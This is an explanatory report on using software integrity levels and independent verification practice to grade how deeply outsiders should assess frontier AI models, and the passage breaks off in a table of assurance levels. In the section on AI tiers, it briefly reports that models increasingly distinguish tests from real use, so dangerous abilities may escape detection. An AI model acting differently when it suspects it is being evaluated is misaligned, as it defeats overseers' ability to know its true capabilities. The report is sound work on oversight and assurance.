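# Using risk tiers to set the depth of external frontier AI assessment, on the model of software integrity levels

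## What integrity levels and AI risk tiers are

A software integrity level is a grade that engineers give software based on how much harm its failure could do and how likely that failure is. The grade determines which checks the software must pass before use, and often who may carry them out. Car companies, for example, can follow the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels of the international standard ISO 26262 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

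Lawmakers and AI companies now grade AI as well. A risk tier is any grade that sorts AI models, systems or developers by presumed risk and attaches duties to the result. A company whose model is in a higher tier may have to report more, guard the model better or test it more thoroughly. It may also have to accept external assessment, meaning examination by outsiders it does not control. The depth of an assessment depends on how much access and time the outsiders get, which methods they use, how independent they are, and how many of the company's claims they check.

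### Verification, validation and independence

Verifying software means showing that it matches its specification, while validating it means showing that it does what its users need. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, by a US National Research Council committee, defines the terms in roughly this way and adds that practitioners no longer try to separate them and treat "V&V" as a single activity. NASA's loss of a spacecraft in 1999 shows why both matter.

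The Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite for Mars. On the way there, it used flywheels to hold its orientation and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove built-up momentum from the wheels. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft's course. A ground program called Small Forces calculated the size of each nudge and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The program used pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds required by the file's specification, so the navigators' software underestimated every nudge by a factor of 4.45. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up over nine months. The team had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above the planet. Corrected calculations later put the closest approach at 57 kilometres, well below the 80-kilometre minimum that engineers thought survivable, according to NASA's *Mars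 Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

Verification here would have required only opening the file and the specification and comparing the units. Validation would have meant running the whole chain, from thruster data to predicted path, and checking whether the prediction was accurate. Validation can catch errors that verification cannot. If the specification itself had named the wrong unit, the program could have matched it perfectly and the orbiter would still have flown too low. The investigators found no sign that anyone had run such an end-to-end test on the ground software. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quotes Tom Gavin of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who accepted that people make errors but faulted his own side for not checking the whole chain and catching this one.

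The investigators also could not tell whether the ground software had undergone independent verification and validation, or IV&V. The software verification and validation standard from the engineering association IEEE (2005) reserves that term for work by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The National Research Council committee explained what each kind of independence involves. Technically independent checkers form their own understanding of the problem and, where they can, use their own tools. Managerial independence lets them choose what to examine, how and when, and financial independence prevents the developer from cutting off their funding partway through. The US Navy arranged such independence for its Trident submarine software by having one laboratory write it and another check it.

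The Air Force told the committee that outside checkers caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that their findings arrived later the further they were from the developers' daily work. A team inside the company gets answers sooner, but it shares the company's habits and pressures, so it tends to overlook the same things.

No organisation has the resources to apply every check to every program, so someone has to decide which programs get them all. That decision went wrong on the Mars Climate Orbiter too. The onboard version of the calculation correctly used metric units, but the version on the ground was faulty, and investigators found that staff had too little training in recognising which ground software was critical to the mission. In *Deficiencies in Mission Critical Software Development for Mars Climate Orbiter* (2000), NASA concluded that projects should identify their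 mission-critical software, and that staff must then take part in its major design reviews, code walkthroughs and acceptance test reviews.

An integrity level is a grade based on a judgement about the likelihood and consequence of failure. Each level sets minimum tasks, which are checks that somebody must carry out whatever the developer would prefer. Higher levels require more tasks and more rigorous work, as in IEEE's standard 1012, whose current edition was published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

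### Frontier models and the people who examine them

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad suite of tests. Under that definition, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model because the state of the art has advanced.

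A developer first trains a base model on an enormous body of text and other data, then trains it further to turn it into a product. Other people may then modify or copy the model to make new ones, called derivatives. They might fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, or distil it, which means training a second model to imitate its outputs. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put such open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and warn that people can tamper with them and run them without oversight.

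A company can also make a model the core of an agent system by connecting it to tools, memory, permissions and control software so that it can carry out tasks. The Singapore document singles out the ability to act as what distinguishes agents from earlier generative models. An agent with access to a bank account can send a mistaken payment, whereas a chatbot can only draft the instruction for it. Different companies may train the model, build the agent and run the computers, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that none of them can ensure an agent's reliability and security alone.

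Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already examine frontier models, as do private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues report that the two government bodies found safety problems when testing models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. According to the same paper, most outside assessment relies on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract that the public rarely sees, and the developer can heavily influence what the assessors look at, when they look, and what they publish.

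AI assessment borrows terms from software checking but uses them a little more loosely. For Brundage and colleagues, verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, system or company, and assessment covers either or both. The looser usage is understandable because no developer can list in advance everything a general-purpose model will be able to do, whereas the orbiter's engineers had a document that named the correct unit. An assessor can still check the model against particular promises, but much of the work is finding out what the model can do.

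### Grades of danger, of safeguards and of assessment

People in AI policy use "levels" to describe three different things: how dangerous a model could be, how strong the protections around it are, and how thoroughly someone has checked. The names of the levels do little to show which is meant. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra precautions. Anthropic has used "AI Safety Level" for a package of safeguards. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade the confidence an audit can provide, so an auditor could properly conclude with high assurance that a company's safety practices are poor.

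Feakins and colleagues, who come to AI from safety engineering and law, group the Google and Anthropic schemes as "security levels" and describe them as a potential analogue of safety integrity levels. The comparison holds in part, since in each case a judgement about risk leads to a demand for protection. But a company can decide that a model is dangerous, add safeguards and fully satisfy its own policy without an outsider having tested anything.

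Software engineers define integrity levels in different ways. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety integrity level as a target for reducing risk, while the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 grades the importance of the software to its user. ISO/IEC/IEEE's later standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines an integrity level as a degree of confidence that a system meets a stated claim, and notes that the relevant communities have never agreed on what "integrity" means in the phrase. The 2023 standard then uses each level of risk as the basis for a different required degree of confidence, which is the step that matters for AI. An integrity level therefore ties the grade of assessment to the grade of danger. The strength of the safeguards is a separate matter, which the assessors may well have to examine.

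In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had failed to establish that the models were safe, but they had not found them to be dangerous, so the stronger safeguards were not a grade of danger. They were not a grade of assessment either, because the decision to add safeguards is no evidence of how thoroughly outsiders examined the models. If anything, the uncertainty behind that decision is a reason to want a more searching outside examination.

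### Can an AI tier fix the external tasks?

The practical question is whether an AI model's tier could determine which tasks external assessors must carry out, as an integrity level determines the minimum tasks for software. A tier that only makes outside testing more likely would not be enough. OpenAI's safety framework has this shortcoming, at least in the passages that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. The company undertakes to work with third-party evaluators if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". This leaves both judgements to the developer, which minimum tasks are meant to prevent.

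Three kinds of tier are candidates for the job:

- Compute thresholds, numbers of training operations above which legal duties begin.
- Legal risk categories, of which the main example is the EU AI Act's stricter class for general-purpose models with systemic risk.
- Capability thresholds, which AI companies write for themselves. Each describes an ability, such as significant help with making a biological weapon, that triggers duties once a model has it.

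Company policies of this last kind have become more common. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Most such arrangements remain voluntary.

Each candidate has to work even though people often set the tier before they know what the model can do. The orbiter's engineers knew what Small Forces was for before anyone wrote it and could have graded it by its role in the mission, but a general-purpose model has no such role. *Second ever international AI safety report published*, in Computer Weekly, quotes the safety report as saying that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Testing the finished model helps less than it used to, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected.

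The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard would allow integrity levels only in areas with a "substantial body of relevant experience" that the people defining the levels understand well. Frontier AI probably does not qualify yet. But where there is less experience, the standard gives more weight to assurance cases (reasoned arguments, with evidence, that a system meets a claim). A tier might therefore require outsiders to examine an assurance case even if no one yet knows enough to prescribe a full list of tests.

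The other difficulty is that models change after they are assessed. Developers update them, change the software around them and build them into agents, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Software changes too, and IEEE requires continual review of an integrity level throughout development. For each proposed change, the people managing the checks determine whether it introduces new hazards or affects the level, and revise the tasks accordingly. AI would need some form of re-tiering, which means moving a model or system to another tier when new evidence or a change calls for it. But the software procedure relies on those people receiving each proposed change, and someone who downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them has no reason to submit one for review.

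## How an integrity level fixes the verification tasks for software

Under IEEE standard 1012, engineers rate how bad a software failure would be and how often the conditions for it will arise, then use a grid to find the integrity level, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). They look up the verification tasks that the level requires, decide how independent the checkers should be, and reassess the level when the design changes.

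IEEE published the first edition of IEEE 1012 in 1986. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, replaced the 2016 one and covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. It still ties the minimum tasks to four integrity levels. The steps are easier to follow in the 2004 edition, which dealt only with software. The 2012 edition has annexes on the 2004 edition's grid and its guidance on independence, and adds a worked example of assigning a level and then changing it. Some individual tasks may have changed since 2004.

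### Reading the level off the grid

A project has to divide its software into elements before grading it. IEEE allows the project to assign a level to a single requirement, function, component or whole subsystem, and to leave out elements whose failure would not affect the system. The verifiers assign the levels in a task called criticality analysis and must record their reasons. The buyer, the supplier, the developer and any independent authority, such as a regulator, should all agree on the result, so the developer has a say in the level but should not decide it alone.

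IEEE sorts the consequences of failure into four grades. A catastrophic failure kills someone, ends the mission, destroys the system's security and safety, or causes extensive financial or social loss. A critical failure causes major and permanent injury, loses part of the mission, or badly damages the system. A marginal failure causes severe injury or illness, or degrades a secondary mission. A negligible failure causes minor injuries, slightly worse performance, or some inconvenience for the operator.

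The likelihood rating is easy to misread. Engineers are not estimating how likely the code is to contain a mistake, which would be little better than a guess before anyone had written it. They estimate how often the system will be in "an operating state that contributes to the error". From most to least likely, the four grades are reasonable, probable, occasional and infrequent, and some industries use probability figures instead. The two ratings together give the level:

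| Likelihood | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Probable | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Occasional | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Infrequent | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

Six of the sixteen cells allow a choice of integrity level. IEEE allowed these overlaps so that people could apply their own view of acceptable risk to each application and account for any precautions. The choice can matter a good deal, because hazard analysis is required at level 3 but not at level 2.

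We can hypothetically grade Small Forces, the ground program that misreported the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster firings. A wrong figure from the program could cause the loss of the spacecraft, which is complete mission failure, so the consequence is catastrophic. The relevant operating state is a thruster firing, since the program had nothing to miscalculate until the thrusters fired. The navigators expected far fewer firings than they got, and an engineer working before launch might have rated them as occasional, for which the grid gives level 3 or 4. Even the lowest likelihood rating, infrequent, would have given level 3, the lowest level in the catastrophic column. The engineer could have reached that result without suspecting a problem with the units.

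A project does not have to use this grid. The main text of the 2004 edition has an alternative in which the level depends on the consequences and on whether they can be mitigated. Level 4 covers grave consequences that nobody can mitigate, while level 3 covers serious consequences that can be at least partly mitigated. A project can also use its own scheme if it maps its levels to IEEE's and documents the mapping. ISO (2023), a general standard on integrity levels that suppliers and buyers can use in their contracts, also prescribes no particular set of levels. But each level needs to have something attached to it. In the earlier version that IEEE (2013) adopted, each level has requirements that people must meet to show that they have achieved it.

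### The minimum tasks

Once the software has a level, the verifiers look up its minimum tasks in a table. To conform to the standard, a project must carry out every one of them for the stages of work it covers. IEEE demands more at level 4 than at level 1, including:

- Contract verification, which means checking, before anyone finalises the contract, that its requirements are consistent and meet the users' needs. This is compulsory only at level 4.
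- Hazard, security and risk analysis, at levels 3 and 4. The verifiers repeat each analysis at eight stages, from the first concept through to maintenance.
- Evaluation of the source code, analysis of the software's interfaces, tests of individual components, and traceability analysis, which follows each requirement through the design, code and tests. These are compulsory at levels 2, 3 and 4.

Software at level 1 still gets a review of its requirements, a test of the complete system and a final report.

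Interface analysis is the task most relevant to the orbiter's fault, because the error was in a file that one program wrote and another read. It is required at level 2 and above. Somebody would therefore have had to examine that file whether Small Forces was assigned level 3 or level 4, though the level could have affected how thoroughly they did so.

The integrity level determines how thoroughly the verifiers do each task as well as which tasks they do. At level 4, they might consider how each module could fail and document their hazard analysis formally. At level 3, they may look only at significant software failures and record the results informally during a design review. Two projects that both report a hazard analysis can therefore have done quite different amounts of work.

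A project can also add optional tasks, such as watching the developer's tests or commissioning an independent risk assessment, but these cannot replace compulsory ones. IEEE expects all this work to run alongside development, because problems reported to developers late take longer and cost more to fix.

### Who does the checking

The three kinds of independence come in degrees, and IEEE adds practical rules for them. Technically independent checkers must have had no part in developing the software. They may share tools such as a compiler with the developers, but they first test each tool for faults that could hide errors in the software, unless it already has a long record of use. Managerially independent checkers report to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' permission. Financial independence means that someone outside the development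 organisation controls the budget for the checks.

Few projects have all three in full. IEEE describes five common arrangements:

| Form of IV&V | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | A separate organisation |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | A separate team that reports to the main contractor |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | A separate organisation working beside the developers |
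| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | The developer's staff, preferably people who did not work on the software |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | The developer's staff, who mainly check that colleagues followed procedures |

Classical independent verification and validation (IV&V) goes with level 4, and the modified form suits level 3. IEEE names no level for the other three forms. Integrated checkers give up some technical independence for speed, since they sit in on the developers' reviews and can report problems at once. A company might use internal checkers when nobody has specified how independent they should be and their knowledge of the software matters more than their objectivity.

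The task table is mandatory for anyone who claims to conform to IEEE 1012, but the five forms of independence appear only in an informative annex. The standard does not assign the tasks to any particular organisation, so a company could carry out every level 4 task with its own staff and still conform. Any requirement to use outsiders has to come from elsewhere. According to the annex, classical IV&V is generally required at level 4 through regulations and other standards that apply to the project.

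The standard is voluntary, but a regulator can give it more force by endorsing it. In 2013 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the methods in the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, as acceptable to its staff for software in the safety systems of nuclear power plants.

### Changing the level and passing it on

A level can rise or fall when the verifiers reassess it. IEEE allows them to recommend technical or procedural precautions that would lower it. Suppose the orbiter's engineers had rated thruster firings as occasional and planned an independent check on the predicted path. They might then have chosen level 3 from the cell that offers 3 or 4. Once the flight showed how often the thrusters fired, the program could have moved into the probable or reasonable row, both of which give level 4, and the verifiers would have had to revise their plans.

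A software system takes the highest level of any element in it, so a single level 4 program makes the whole system level 4. Tools that insert or translate code, such as optimising compilers, take the level of the software they affect, since a faulty compiler could introduce errors into a correct program. Software reused from another project gets a level under the new project's scheme, and the verifiers evaluate it for its new use.

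### Aircraft, industrial equipment and cars

Aviation engineers, whose main guidance document is DO-178C, grade software from A, the highest level, down to E. The level depends on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). DO-178C has no equivalent of IEEE's likelihood rating.

Each level comes with a set of objectives, such as showing that the finished code complies with its requirements. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts the objectives at each level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, adds how many of them require independence:

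| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives | Requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 63 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Near the top of the scale, raising the level adds more requirements for independent checking than new objectives. On Holloway's count, moving from D to C adds 37 objectives but raises the number requiring independence by only three. Moving from C to A adds just eight objectives, while the number requiring independence rises from 8 to 33. Rapita Systems lists 62 objectives for level C, one fewer than Holloway, but the pattern is the same.

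Holloway also made a preliminary classification of the objectives by their role in an argument that the software is fit to fly. Compared with level D, level A has 13 more objectives that bear directly on whether the software is correct and 26 more that bear on how confident people should be that it is. Most of the extra work at level A therefore goes into stronger evidence. For example, one of the 26 is to run tests that cover every statement in the program. The software could be correct even if the tests missed a few statements, but people have better grounds for believing it is correct if the tests missed none.

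DO-178C fixes the objectives and describes activities for meeting them. But Holloway and Graydon point out that an applicant may plan different activities if the certification authority approves. This flexibility is a useful precedent for AI, where a list of specific tests could go out of date quickly.

All of this depends on choosing the right level. Aviation engineers choose it in a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, before they apply DO-178C. In reconstructing the case for level D software, Holloway makes explicit that the entire argument assumes level D is correct. If the engineers missed a way for the software to endanger the aircraft, the developer could meet all 26 objectives and still deliver dangerous software. As a partial remedy, developers who find that they need a requirement nobody gave them must pass it to the people responsible for system safety, who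 look for any new hazard.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, each with a target failure rate. Higher levels require the safety function to fail less often and the assessor to be more independent, from a separate person at the lowest level to a separate organisation at the highest.

Some duties are the same at every level. Under the 61508 Association's (2023) checklist for software assessments, assessors at every level look for evidence of a configuration management system, which tracks versions of the safety analysis, requirements, design documents, source code and test plans. Similarly, Holloway finds that DO-178C sets the same six configuration management objectives at level D as at the higher levels. Even a light assessment is of little use if nobody can tell which version the assessors examined.

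Car engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate a malfunction on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly it could injure people, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where it would be dangerous, and controllability is how well the driver or other people could avoid the harm. A steering failure at motorway speed would rate badly on all three. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's lettering. Like IEEE's likelihood rating, exposure concerns the situation rather than the chance of a bug.

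### How NASA chooses projects for IV&V

NASA applies a coarser filter to whole projects before anyone selects particular pieces of software. Under NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering handbook, programme managers must ensure that three groups of projects get IV&V:

- Category 1 projects, which include human spaceflight, projects with a life-cycle cost above $1 billion and those carrying significant radioactive material.
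- Category 2 projects with payloads in Class A or B, the classes for which NASA will accept least risk. Category 2 covers life-cycle costs from $250 million to $1 billion, as well as cheaper projects with high priority.
- Other projects that the head of a mission directorate selects.

Cost is a rough proxy for harm, because software on a cheap probe can be just as fragile as software on an expensive one. NASA's examples of projects that might need individual selection include small, high-profile missions and missions with experimental software designs. Earlier versions of the requirement left these selections to the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance. The head of a mission directorate now makes them, which looks like a small loss of independence because the decision is closer to the people who run the missions.

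The money threshold only triggers the checkers' involvement. They then do their own risk assessment to decide which parts of the software to analyse, and they update it as the project develops. They also negotiate a plan with the project that covers methods and rigour. The checkers normally come from NASA's own IV&V Facility and can never belong to a company associated with the developer. They start work no later than Key Decision Point A, an early review of whether the project is feasible, or the review of system requirements if the project has no such point.

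A compulsory verification task still needs a budget. When a project qualifies for NASA's IV&V programme but the programme cannot afford to cover it, the project must either pay for the work itself or obtain a formal waiver.

### Five properties for judging AI tiers

These schemes have enough in common to provide a standard for judging AI tiers, although some meet parts of it better than others.

1. The level rests on the harm that a failure could do in a stated use. IEEE grades software as part of a particular system, so the same routine could be level 4 in a spacecraft and level 1 in an office printer.
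2. Engineers set the level early and revise it. They can start early because they usually know the intended use, and hence the worst plausible harm, before they write the code.
3. The level fixes minimum tasks or objectives. A developer may do more, or get approval for a different method, but it may not decide by itself to do less.
4. Independence rises with the level. DO-178C makes this part of the objectives, while under IEEE 1012 a regulator or customer has to demand it.
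5. Parts inherit levels under known rules. Without such rules, a developer could put a dangerous function inside a component with a low grade, or pass level 4 code through a compiler that nobody had checked.

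## What the record of integrity levels shows

There is little evidence that software built to a higher integrity level fails less often than software built to a lower one. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for signs that risk varies with level. He concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) were still quoting his conclusion in *Software safety*.

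### Defects and failures in practice

The most direct comparison of levels comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Around 1996, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems examined its software by static analysis, studying the code without running it. A later article on the results reported no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B software, the top two grades in aviation.

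Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, disputes the article's interpretation of the data. He led one of the Lloyd's Register teams, and he points out that most of the code had not yet gone through verification under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, so the results could hardly show what that verification achieves. The analysts also counted everything from a potentially catastrophic defect to a spelling mistake in a document as an anomaly. They looked only at levels A and B, because examining all the code on the aircraft would have cost too much. Those two levels share almost all their objectives, so this would have been a narrow test even with better data. Daniels does accept that the average program in Ada had fewer defects than the average program in C.

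In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) used operating records to estimate that railway signalling equipment built to SIL 4, the highest of the four safety integrity levels, had been in service for a total of 710 million equipment-hours. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Since a clean record does not prove that the risk is zero, he assumed one accident, which gives a rate of about 1.4 per billion equipment-hours.

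Most unsafe failures never cause an accident, so this accident rate looks better than it should against the SIL 4 target of between one and ten unsafe failures per billion hours. To estimate how many unsafe failures do cause accidents, Short borrowed a ratio from British trains that passed red signals, where there was about one accident for every 500 potentially dangerous incidents. Allowing for a range around that ratio, he inferred between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per billion hours, which is the target band for SIL 2.

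Short blames missing data for much of the shortfall. When he added a guess at the equipment he could not count, the estimate fell to about ten failures per billion hours, just at the edge of the SIL 4 band. But his assumption of one accident is not especially cautious, because equipment that averaged one accident per 710 million hours would still have a 37% chance of running that long without one. He also had no figures for lower levels, so even with a perfect record he could not have shown how much the extra SIL 4 work contributed.

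Habli and colleagues cite another encouraging result, Shooman's 1996 analysis of aviation software in service, which suggested failure rates below one per ten million hours. Short says this analysis also covered only software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Railway companies keep failure records, but Short says they are unlikely to publish them, and some faults disappear before anyone can trace them. A fair comparison of integrity levels would need similar programs developed at different levels, which few companies would have reason to pay for.

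### Why following the process does not establish a failure rate

Using the development methods that IEC 61508 attaches to a level does not guarantee the level's target failure rate. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, attributes the choice of methods to value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim to have met the target. He warns against an argument that Hamilton and Rees had identified, that a system is SIL 3 because the customer required a SIL 3 system and the developer followed the SIL 3 process. The developer has shown only that it followed the process and produced the evidence the process calls for. That evidence increases confidence in the software, but it is usually too weak to show that the software meets the target.

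*Software SILs*, in the SCSC Newsletter, similarly objects that any link between recommended techniques and a failure rate could at best hold on average, so a particular project could use all the techniques and still miss its target. DO-178B avoided this mistake by stating that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

Redmill also objects to treating a level as a property of the product alone. The safety of "a SIL 3 pump", as a salesman might call it, depends on the system it goes into. The level also does not show which qualities the engineers concentrated on. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing because of a momentary loss of power. The controllers had no radar for about an hour while the system was restarted and recalibrated. Once it had crashed, they needed fast recovery more than high reliability.

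### How long a test would take

The obvious alternative is to run the finished software and count its failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed why this is hopeless for most life-critical systems. Suppose the chance of a failure during a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/μ), where μ is the average time to a failure. Putting in 10 hours and 10⁻⁹ gives:

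μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testers with one copy of the system should therefore expect to wait ten billion hours for the first failure. Running several copies at once divides the wait by the number of copies:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. The testers could instead require a failure-free run about three times as long as μ, which would give 95% confidence that the software met the target, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. With 10,000 copies, that would take some 340 years.

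Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, track the improvement and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

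The other is to have separate teams write three versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version runs once a second and fails independently once in a million runs, the chance of two failing together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. But if programmers tend to make the same mistakes, that chance could be as high as one in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

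According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate no better than one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Level A aviation software corresponds to one failure per billion hours, at least 100,000 times stricter.

There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. A flight-control system, by contrast, receives about ten inputs a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard in such a case may miss a chance to reduce risk.

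### The case for using levels anyway

Redmill still did not call for abandoning integrity levels, which he regarded as a convenient tool. He thought engineers could do without them in principle, since the risk analysis behind a level already contains the information needed to choose the methods. Even SIL 1 requires sound basic practice: a quality system, documented decisions, thorough verification and validation, and independent assessment. Higher levels add rigour to these basics. Putting more effort into checks is sensible where a failure would do more harm, even if nobody can say how many failures each extra task prevents.

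The worst program on the C-130J shows the value of a common minimum. Daniels analysed it and found 500 anomalies per thousand lines of code. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the program. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design. Anyone could see from these faults, without knowing the failure rate, that the program was unfit to fly. The certification representative rejected it, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

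Habli and colleagues argue that a rigorous process makes test results more trustworthy, but someone still has to explain how those results show that this particular software performs its safety functions. That is a reason to add an explicit argument about the product, which they see as a better guide to the necessary work than a fixed process.

### How Boeing graded MCAS

Matching effort to the grade works only if the grade is right. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle, so a faulty reading could make it push the nose down when the angle was safe.

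On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, according to testimony from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll to 346.

Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During development, it extended the function to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian investigators found that with the higher limit, MCAS moved the tail much further than the original safety assessment specified (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). They also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier.

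In its functional hazard analysis, which rates the effects of each way a function could fail, Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with the trim controls or cut off power to the tail's trim system (Bellamy, 2019). This reasoning had some basis, since the crew on the flight before the Lion Air accident did cut off the power. But Boeing did not raise the rating to reflect the much larger limit on MCAS movement.

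The rating affected how closely Boeing examined the failure. AirInsight quotes the investigators' finding that a "major" rating did not require a more rigorous analysis. AirlineRatings reports that, because of the lower rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or examine repeated false activations. A review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2021), lists both the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues.

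Redmill had warned about this sort of oversight in 2000. He wrote that people who grade safety functions often forget that the functions can themselves be dangerous. His example was a fire-suppression system that discharges onto a roomful of people when there is no fire.

### Errors in the grade and errors in the tasks

The "major" rating was a grading error, and so was keeping it after the tail limit had more than quadrupled. Boeing could leave out the simulator tests because that rating did not require them. A higher rating would probably also have forced a design change, since the Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and a redundant system. More testing of the code against its specification would have helped little, because the specified behaviour was dangerous.

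Other errors could have undermined the analysis at any grade. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. A more rigorous analysis with the same assumption might have been just as reassuring. The NTSB issued a report on such assumptions in September 2019, with seven recommendations to the FAA.

The FAA had also commissioned an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", according to Reuters. This failure in the analysis would also have made the function harder to grade, because nobody reading one document could see everything MCAS might do.

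Outside scrutiny was also weak. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft, and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. Some of the people approving design changes for the FAA were Boeing employees, and the panel found signs that the company had put undue pressure on them. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA's "limited involvement" left it unable to properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work on MCAS.

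This points to a circular problem in any scheme that uses a grade to decide how closely outsiders look. A low grade gives them less reason to examine a function, but looking closely may be the only way to discover that the grade is too low. Someone independent of the developer therefore has to check the grade before anyone uses it to reduce other checks, and again when the function gains more power.

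## Proposed grades of depth for external AI assessment

A software integrity level sets how thoroughly software is checked according to the harm its failure could cause. Several groups have proposed grades for how thoroughly frontier AI is checked, but these grades are not tied to potential harm. The most detailed are the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. At each higher level, auditors accept less without verifying it.

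The levels apply to a whole company because an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. For example, an auditor who examined only a company's well-guarded public chatbot would miss a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions, or model weights that are easy to steal.

Much of the difference between levels is in auditors' access to the models. With black-box access, auditors send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights and the calculations inside the model. Grey-box access is between the two.

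| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
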